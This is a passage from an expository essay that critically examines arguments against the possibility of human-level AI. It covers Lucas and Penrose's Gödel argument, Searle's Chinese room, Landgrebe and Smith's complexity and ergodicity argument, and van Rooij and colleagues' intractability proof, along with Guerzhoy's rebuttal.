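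Chalmers answers that "I know that I am sound" leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where belief means being unassailably sure. Take a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- Whenever she can assert A, she can assert B(A).
- She knows that she accepts the consequences of her beliefs: if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
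- She knows that she is aware of her beliefs: if B(A), then B(B(A)).
- She asserts that she believes no contradiction: not B(false).

Gödel's method supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to not B(G), or "I do not believe this sentence". A reasoner who is sure that she believes no contradictions can see that if she believed G, she would believe both that she believed it and that she didn't. She concludes that she doesn't believe G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now asserts G, and therefore also that she believes it, which contradicts her conclusion.

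The proof doesn't assume that this reasoner follows a program, so she could be an immaterial soul. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that we are F. We should instead give up the claim that we know for certain that we are sound. Penrose could claim only to be very confident that we are sound, but someone could also write a program that assigned a high probability to its own soundness.

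Logicians who tried to state Penrose's later argument precisely had similar problems. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro found that the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to all sentences, including those about truth, and that this makes its premises inconsistent. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* likewise concludes that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way.

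Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that even an idealised human mind could never settle by proof. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proves this within a formal system suited to Penrose's argument. Someone who thinks that we are machines can accept the second possibility.

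### Non-computable physics

Penrose also proposed an account of how the brain could do what no computer can. Penrose (1990) agrees that minds depend on the same physical laws as everything else, but points out that a precise mathematical law need not be computable. It might determine exactly what happens next even though no program could work it out.

Penrose expects to find a non-computable law of physics where quantum physics meets the physics of everyday objects. An electron can be in a combination of several states at once, but nobody sees a cricket ball in two places. Physicists call the change from a combination to one definite state the collapse of the wave function. Penrose suspects that collapse is a real physical event involving gravity, that the correct theory of it will be non-computable, and that the brain uses it in conscious thought. In *Shadows of the Mind* he suggested that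 this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He acknowledges that most physicists see no need for a new theory.

Penrose thinks that the brain uses non-computable physics mainly because of the argument from Gödel's theorem. As Chalmers says, a reader who rejects that argument has little reason left to accept the proposed physics. Chalmers also doubts that the proposal helps explain consciousness, because it is no easier to see why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

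If Penrose were right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would be false, and even a quantum computer of Deutsch's kind wouldn't help. Chalmers pointed out that engineers could still try to build a device that uses the same physics as the brain. Penrose himself says a properly intelligent device would have to, though he prefers not to call it a machine and thinks we don't yet know enough physics to construct one even in principle.

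Lucas makes a similar concession. If a very complicated device could deal with its own Gödel sentence, he would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. So both men allow for artificial minds but rule out the digital computer as a way of making one.

### Why machine proofs don't settle it

Computers now prove new mathematical theorems, but this doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose. Lucas had already granted that machines could produce truths of arithmetic far better than people can. His argument requires only that, for each machine, there is one truth it can't produce. A computer that derives a thousand new theorems from the usual axioms still corresponds to a formal system, and if that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence won't be among those theorems. However, nobody has shown that a mathematician can prove the Gödel sentence of her own brain.

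*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) presents a more recent Gödel-style limit on AI, but explicitly does not aim to show a gap between AI and human reasoning.

New proofs found by computers are stronger evidence against Penrose's wider views. He held that mathematical insight does not come from following an algorithm, and he guessed that no ordinary computer would properly pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future. Each time a computer finds a proof that seemed to need insight, there is less for non-computable physics to explain. Penrose could reply that the computer found the proof in a different way, as he said of chess programs, which relied more on calculation than on judgement. But he would then have to admit that finding such proofs does not require whatever is special about the brain.

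### The Chinese room

Searle grants computers much more than Penrose does. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer.

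To show that this isn't understanding, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself:

1. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese.
2. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which includes a story and some questions about it.
3. He has a set of rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
4. He and the people who write the rules become so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
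5. He is now doing everything that a computer with this program would do, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) reduces the Chinese room argument to three premises: programs are purely syntactic (they consist of rules for handling symbols), minds have semantics (their thoughts are about something), and syntax is not enough for semantics.

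According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But something can be true of a system inside a person without being true of the person. A laptop that emulates an old games console can run games that the laptop's own operating system can't, even though the emulated console exists only inside the laptop. Penrose, who opposes strong AI, similarly says that even if an algorithm had some awareness, the person carrying it out need not share it. He finds Searle's argument persuasive for programs as simple as Schank's but inconclusive for much more complicated ones.

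Searle does better when he asks why anyone should think the whole system understands. The only evidence is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the replies are all about who or what understands but none of them defines understanding.

According to the robot reply, the symbols would have meaning if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, because the symbol for "hamburger" would then be connected to hamburgers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot, unaware that some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, so he understands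 no more than before. He adds that the reply concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough. It does, but people could still build a robot with a camera. His answer also has the same weakness as before, since it depends on what the man inside knows rather than on what the robot knows.

Searle also considers a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to Chalmers's emulation. He imagines a man running the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In the BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) adds that a computer simulation of a storm won't leave anyone wet. But a simulated calculator still gives the right sum. Simulated thinking is real thinking if thinking is more like addition than like a storm, which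 the thought experiment can't settle.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether Searle's argument targets only older programs that follow explicit rules for symbols or also neural networks. In his 1984 lecture, Searle said that the argument depends on what a digital computer is and has nothing to do with the state of technology. It should therefore apply to a large language model, which consists of arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand. At one operation a second, producing one short word would take more than 60,000 years for a model that uses a trillion adjustable numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as deeply divided over whether such models understand what they read and write.

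### Capability without understanding

Even if Searle is right, a machine could still do people's intellectual work. He assumes from the start that the computer's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour. A machine could take a translator's job without understanding Chinese. Searle denies that the program alone gives the machine understanding, which matters to anyone who thinks that human-level AI must have a mind.

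Searle allows that people could build something with a mind. Brooks dismissed both the Gödel argument and the Chinese room as refusals to accept that we are machines, but Searle says that a machine could obviously think, since we are machines that do. He thinks that an artificial brain with the same causal powers as ours would understand, and that other chemistry might work too. He compares the question about chemistry to whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll, which only experiments can answer.

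The Gödel argument, by contrast, would limit what a computer can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a computer with the same cognitive abilities as people. But on his version the difference could be as small as one Gödel sentence per machine, and no job has required people to judge the Gödel sentence of their own brain. Lucas calls the question on which machines fail "niggling, even trivial". Penrose draws a much stronger conclusion, that computation could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. If he were right, no digital computer could behave like a person in every respect, however fast it was or however long its builders worked on it.

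## The argument that the mind is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also think that no computer will ever match a human being, but they rely on neither Gödel's theorem nor new physics. Their objection is that nobody will ever have a good enough mathematical model of the brain to run on a computer. In slightly simplified form, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), argue:

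1. Human-level AI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
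6. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

They use "impossible" to mean "not ever", and they apply it even to machines with the general abilities of a crow. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Line 1 comes from the definition of human-level AI, so the dispute is about the other four.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations. A computer is a logic system however many parts it has, so a system can be complicated without being complex in their sense. The philosopher Jonathan Simon explains the seven features they look for in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024). A complex system typically has most or all of these:

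- Its boundaries shift, parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- How its parts interact depends on what kind of part they are, and a part's role can change.
- All four basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to the path it will take.
- It draws energy from outside, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and the line between the two keeps moving.
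- It is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start can grow into large ones later.

Living things generally have all seven features. But Rapaport notices that the book also comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for technology to rely on. That definition makes line 4 true automatically, but the claim that the brain is complex then needs proof. If "complex" instead means having the seven features, the brain clearly is complex, but line 4 needs proof. The argument works only if the word means the same thing in both lines.

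Some of the seven features don't prevent useful models. No general formula gives the exact paths of three or more bodies that attract each other by gravity, and their motion can be chaotic. But as Simon points out, good approximations were enough for NASA to collect samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and bring them home. NASA still can't forecast the weather a month ahead. Complexity rules out only some predictions, so it matters which ones a human-level machine would need.

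The book also offers a short proof of line 4. A computer is a logic system, so whatever runs on it is a process of a logic system and can't adequately model a system of any other kind. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it models. A paper map is flat, but it can still show how high the hills are. He puts more weight on the rest of the book's case, which goes through the known kinds of mathematical model and argues that each fails. This survey may well be right about every method it covers, but it can't cover methods that nobody has invented.

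### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rest most of the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity *X* that varies with time, that means:

> lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of *X* over one run that goes on forever, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over one run never converges.

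Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that they take from Ole Peters, who writes about ergodicity in economics. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor looks attractive:

> ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

The average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But over a long run, a single player wins about as often as she loses. A win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so she typically loses about 5 per cent of her wealth each round.

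Two rounds show how both can be true. A player who starts with £100 ends with £225 after two wins, £90 after a win and a loss in either order, and £36 after two losses. These four outcomes are equally likely and average £110.25, but three of the four lose money. After a hundred rounds the average is about £13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. About 86 per cent of players end up with less than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

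This is a good warning against using a group average to advise one person. It doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are hard to model, because simple arithmetic models this one exactly. In *n* rounds, the chance of exactly *k* wins is C(*n*, *k*)/2ⁿ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* wins among *n* rounds. A player with *k* wins finishes with 1.5ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ times her starting sum. A program could learn the gamble from one player's record by noting the two factors and counting how often each occurs, because the coin tosses are ergodic even though her wealth is not.

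Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because those have no recurrent patterns for a model to use. But then a model would fail because the patterns are missing, not because the system is non-ergodic. Human behaviour also has plenty of recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that LLMs have a working model of mostly correct syntax. We can't tell from the definition of ergodicity how much more of intelligent behaviour follows patterns that a machine could find.

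### From training data to a changing world

The paper connects ergodicity to machine learning through a standard result in statistics. Suppose a program learns to predict how long bus journeys take. Each example pairs the facts about a journey, *x*, with the time it really took, *y*. The program's guess is *f*(*x*), and a loss function ℓ measures how wrong the guess was. Training makes the average loss over *n* examples small:

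> R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Passengers care about the expected loss *R* on future journeys. With enough examples, and a program that isn't too flexible, statisticians can show that *R* will probably be close to R̂, the average loss on the examples. But they have to assume that future journeys come from the same distribution as the examples, with the same conditions and outcomes occurring with the same probabilities. If the city closes a bridge, a tiny error on last year's journeys doesn't guarantee a small error on future ones.

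Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution of data a model is used on will always differ from the distribution it was trained on. On this view, no sample of human behaviour could be adequate for training.

This step confuses non-ergodicity with a change in the odds, though either can occur without the other. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and everyone draws one coin and tosses it for the rest of their life. The process is non-ergodic, because half of all tosses are heads but each person sees only heads or only tails. Yet the process never changes, and a program that had studied a hundred people could predict all of a new person's later tosses after seeing the first. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, and so is rolling a loaded one, but a program that learned the odds from the fair die will be wrong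 about the loaded one.

They could drop ergodicity and say that the world keeps changing in ways that no past data covers. That is true, and it is a serious problem for machine learning. But it means only that a program isn't guaranteed to work in new conditions, not that it will fail. The bus program might do quite well after the bridge closes if its examples included earlier roadworks and it had learned how traffic spreads to other streets.

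Landgrebe and Smith make a much bolder prediction, that machines will not cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words, so most sensible sentences of that length are new when someone writes them, and LLMs routinely answer such sentences. The prediction makes more sense if it refers to new kinds of situations. Only tests can show how well machines handle those. Despite their distrust of benchmarks, Landgrebe and Smith grant that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to exclude training material.

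Landgrebe and Smith's book also describes AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its algorithms played against each other and arrived at strategies that were in none of the games its engineers had supplied. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this works only in confined settings with fixed rules. That's a fair answer, but with it they give up the idea that examples limit what a trained system can do, and are left with the narrower claim that nothing similar will work in an open world.

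Defenders of neural networks sometimes reply with a theorem: for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some large enough network matches it to any chosen accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and conclude that the capacity to represent intelligent behaviour isn't the obstacle. They object, correctly, that training may not find such a network even though it exists. They also object that the theorem presupposes a stable function to match, and that complex systems don't supply one. This second objection is less convincing, because a fixed function may seem to change when part of its input has been left out. The right reply to "Are you coming?" changes from hour to hour, so no fixed function of those three words can give it, but a fixed function of the whole conversation, the time and the news might.

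### How people cope

People live in the same changing world and have no complete model of it either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say the brain copes "without any preparation". If they are right, acting well in a complex world doesn't require an adequate model of it.

Simon grants for the sake of argument that nobody can adequately model some complex systems, and then asks what it means to cope with them. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people would, then humans don't cope, since they get caught in storms and lose money on shares. If it means only managing as well as people do, nobody has shown that a computer would need such models to do it.

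They don't accept this as a reconstruction of their argument. Their own explanation is that human beings are complex systems that evolved to cope with other complex systems, while a computer is a logic system. But this assumes that a logic system can't cope with complex systems, which is what they set out to prove. "Without any preparation" is also an exaggeration. A person who meets a new situation has already spent a childhood learning, and her brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

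Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. In discussing self-driving cars, for example, they ask for reliability that only mathematical proof can give, although human drivers crash. He adds that a perfect model might even be a handicap, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument, and their book's definitions partly support them. The book requires a machine to handle the world about as well as people do, and it counts a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose. But Rapaport's criticism has some basis in the book, which also says that inexact predictions are insufficient for a machine that is to substitute for people in complex tasks.

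Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the actual weather only in part. The comparison supports their critics more than it supports them. A forecast has to match the actual weather, but a storm in a flight simulator only has to be realistic. Chaos therefore ruins the forecast without making the simulated storm any less realistic. A human-level machine is more like the flight simulator, since it has to give a good answer, not the exact answer a particular person would have given.

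### Building without a theory

Line 2 is the claim that the only way to get human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport separates emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A pocket calculator, for example, gets the same sums as a clerk without following the clerk's steps. He says most AI researchers want simulation. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

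According to line 3, engineers need a predictive model of whatever they emulate. Rapaport answers that people have built steam engines without a complete mathematical analysis of them. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers but can fly. An anonymous reader makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), and suggests that complexity might rule out formal guarantees that an AI is safe without ruling out the AI itself.

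They answer that a trained network is a mathematical model too, but this is a different sense of "model". In line 4, a model of a complex system predicts what that system will do. A trained network is a formula that turns inputs into outputs, and it can be useful without predicting what anybody's brain will do. They also say that training can't produce an adequate formula of this kind, but their reason is the argument about changing distributions, which shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

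The best-known reply on their side comes from Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, though he rejects their reassurance about the dangers of AI. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) accepts that nobody can completely model a complex system and supports this with examples from their book. Nobody has a mathematical model of even the most primitive single-celled organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. A computer would also struggle to work out how long to pause in a conversation, because the right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals.

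The single-celled organism is good evidence against copying life molecule by molecule, but an engineer who wants intelligent behaviour may not need to copy a cell, just as an aircraft designer doesn't need to copy a bird's internal organs. The pause shows how much context matters, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn from examples to pause about as well as most people, who also misjudge pauses. Fjelland also holds that a computer is not "in the world" and so can't in principle tell an object from a representation of it. That objection doesn't depend on complexity, and anyone who accepts it still has to explain why cameras and robotic arms wouldn't help.

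### The kind of impossibility they can claim

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" mainly to mean mathematically impossible. A problem is impossible in this sense if mathematics alone rules out a solution, whatever the technology. One of their examples is the halting problem.

The halting problem is to write a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If someone had written it, someone else could write a second program that applies the first to itself and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". Either result would be wrong, so nobody can ever write a program that solves the halting problem, even in a language that doesn't exist yet.

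Rapaport objects that they have no proof like this one, and that they infer the failure of all mathematics from the failure of known mathematics. In their book, they accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but argue that the advance would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg concluded it would never happen. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

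They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. A perpetual motion machine would break thoroughly tested laws of physics, but nobody knows of a law that a human-level machine would break. They appeal to the thermodynamics of systems that take in energy and never settle down. Such systems are hard to describe, but brains are systems of this kind, and they are intelligent while obeying the laws of thermodynamics.

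In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, so they deny only that human-level AI is technically feasible. This claim is weaker than "mathematically impossible", a phrase they still use in the abstract. Rapaport is willing to grant that human-level AI is practically impossible with current mathematics, but their claim is stronger than that because it is meant to hold for all time.

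That makes the argument a claim about mathematicians and engineers. Near the end of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, with or without the help of trained networks. They may be right, but they would also have to show that no machine can do people's intellectual work without such mathematics.

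## The argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will ever have a good enough mathematical model of the mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do is possible in principle. But they claim to prove mathematically that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look like a human mind but isn't remotely like one.

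### Easy to check, hard to solve

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to carry out.

Some problems, such as large sudokus, have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can also solve in that time. If the two classes were the same, there would be fast methods for solving enormous sudokus, breaking the best encryption and proving theorems automatically (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

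A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for everything in NP. The usual way to prove this is by a reduction, which turns a method for one problem into a method for another. For example, a machine that can only add, subtract, halve and square numbers can also multiply them, because

> ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

A machine that can square numbers can multiply 3 by 4 by working out (7² − 3² − 4²) / 2 = (49 − 9 − 16) / 2 = 12. So if multiplication were slow on every possible machine, squaring would have to be slow too.

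NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every input to an NP-hard problem, but some method may be fast on nearly all the inputs anyone cares about.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many samples as she has time for. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, *b*, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. From these she must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

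> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is how often it would do so by picking behaviours at random. The extra amount ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every polynomial fraction, such as 1/n³, as situations get longer. Ingenia only has to succeed with some small probability that meets the same condition.

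The conditions favour her in other ways. Her data contain no errors, she knows that a suitable program exists, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A small case shows why learning can still be hard. Suppose a situation consists of ten yes-or-no facts and the right response is also yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and a rule must give an answer for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. After seeing the right answers for 1,000 of the situations, Ingenia would still have nearly 17 million rules that fit all her data. For any situation she hasn't seen, half of those rules give "yes" and half give "no".

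The limit on program length helps, because there are far fewer short programs than rules. Suppose the limit is 200 bits and some program within it is always right. About 1,400 random samples would almost certainly expose every program that is wrong more than a tenth of the time. But there are more than 10⁶⁰ programs to test, so Ingenia could have all the data she needs and still never finish the search.

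### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues reduce a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance to Ingenia's problem. The input is random strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a limit *k* on program length. It comes with a guarantee that either some efficient program within the limit predicts the label every time, or no program within the limit, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true.

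That sounds easy, since the two cases are so different, but it is NP-hard. The result comes from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples.
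4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
6. This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none. Therefore no fast method solves Ingenia's problem.

If, for example, one run in a hundred produces a program that is right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. On 10,000 new samples, a successful program should get about 5,500 right. If no program can beat a coin toss, the best of the thousand should get only about 5,160 right.

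Step 6 depends on the belief that P and NP are different. Because the procedure uses random samples, it also depends on the slightly stronger belief that random choices don't make NP-hard problems tractable. Both assumptions are reasonable, but step 2 is much more doubtful.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the proof switches to a different problem. He points out that Ingenia's samples are supposed to come from human behaviour, so her method only has to work on that. But step 2 gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can sample efficiently. The appendix to the proof accordingly requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

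The reduction from multiplication to squaring would fail in the same way if the machine could square only the number 12. However fast such a machine was, we could learn nothing from it about how hard multiplication is.

If Ingenia's problem is about people, step 2 is a mistake. If it is about every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, the proof works, but it shows only that some of these distributions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. The output of a well-designed cipher is an example, because it is easy to produce but looks random to anyone without the key.

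Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that people have already done. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to single abilities such as perception and language as well as to whole minds. They add that engineers couldn't get round it by building a mind in pieces, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. But the mathematics doesn't depend on any facts about people, so anyone could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that learning to label the photographs is intractable. Yet the eight-layer network of 2012 learned to label them quite well. A similar substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

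Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People who play chess mostly follow its rules, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is hard to learn. He doesn't claim that its structure makes it easy to learn, and nobody has proved that it does.

### Hard problems that people solve every day

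Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false statements is true for any combination of their values. SAT is NP-hard, so if P and NP are different, every method will be slow on some formulas. Yet engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs, on formulas with so many thousands of statements that trying every combination would take far too long.

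SAT is provably easy for some kinds of formula. Suppose you are planning a dinner and every condition involves at most two guests, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carla can't both come". If you leave out Ann, you have to invite Bob, and then you have to leave out Carla. Each choice forces others, so you soon reach either a contradiction or a part of the guest list that works. SAT with conditions like these, called 2-SAT, is tractable. If a condition can involve three guests, leaving one out may still leave a choice between the other two, and the problem becomes NP-hard. So even though SAT is hard in general, a particular dinner may be easy to plan.

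According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), advances in AI and other computing have already brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbroken. We would expect this if many practical problems are easier than the worst case. Nobody has proved that NP problems must be hard on average if they are hard in the worst case. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* notes that a mildly stronger version of its result would prove this.

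The low bar in Ingenia's problem also makes the conclusions about existing systems hard to believe. Van Rooij and colleagues say these systems fail to meet it, which means they can't do even slightly better than chance. But there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters and spaces, and nearly all are gibberish. A chatbot that replied sensibly to one message in a hundred would be far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. Rigorous tests do find differences, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than random typing. Its performance might collapse in more complex situations, but the theorem doesn't establish how complex they would have to be.

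### Barriers to a better proof

Guerzhoy thinks it makes sense to try to repair the proof but sees several barriers. A mathematician would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it, which nobody has done. It would not be enough to say that such behaviour is "almost" arbitrary without proving that too.

Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that is too hard to learn. People can follow many different algorithms, and some of these may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but their notes would then be part of their behaviour and could make the algorithm much easier to learn. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But another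 person couldn't either, so a program that failed at this would not fall short of human level.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for ten yes-or-no facts, only 22 depend on at most one of the facts. A learner that considers only those 22 can find the right one from five well-chosen examples. The 2012 network had a more useful bias. It looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so it didn't have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each part of the picture.

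The right bias can make a learning problem far easier. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses some of n switches and the other tries to work out which. The second player sees random settings of all the switches, and for each setting is told whether an odd or even number of the chosen ones are on. With a hundred switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, and a neural network trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments, is very unlikely to find the right one. But each example gives a simple equation about which switches were chosen, and a program designed to solve such equations needs slightly more than a hundred examples and about a million steps.

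Van Rooij had described the result more cautiously before the paper appeared. Neerlandistiek (2024) reported from a talk that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they design a learning method. Even this version overstates the result, because the proof isn't about human cognition.

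A deeper difficulty is that NP-hardness describes how quickly the work grows across an endless supply of different problems, and human behaviour is just one of them. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program that behaves like a person exists. So there is also a very fast "learning method" that ignores its samples and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but because it exists, the claim that no fast method exists is false for the human case.

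Children are a more realistic example. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human thinking has to run in a realistic amount of time, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the tractable cognition thesis. If thinking is also computation, then a newborn's brain already contains a practical method for learning to behave like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that method, and that engineers may never find one as good. That may be true, but their theorem is about learning from samples, not how hard it is to invent a learning method.

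### Later work

Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it. Newer mathematics hasn't filled the gap either. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show that further problems related to learning are NP-hard, but only under extra assumptions from cryptography and the theory of proofs. Their results also concern learning in general rather than learning from people.

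Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If physicalism is true, a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. Someone who thinks producing such creatures is intractable must therefore believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe.

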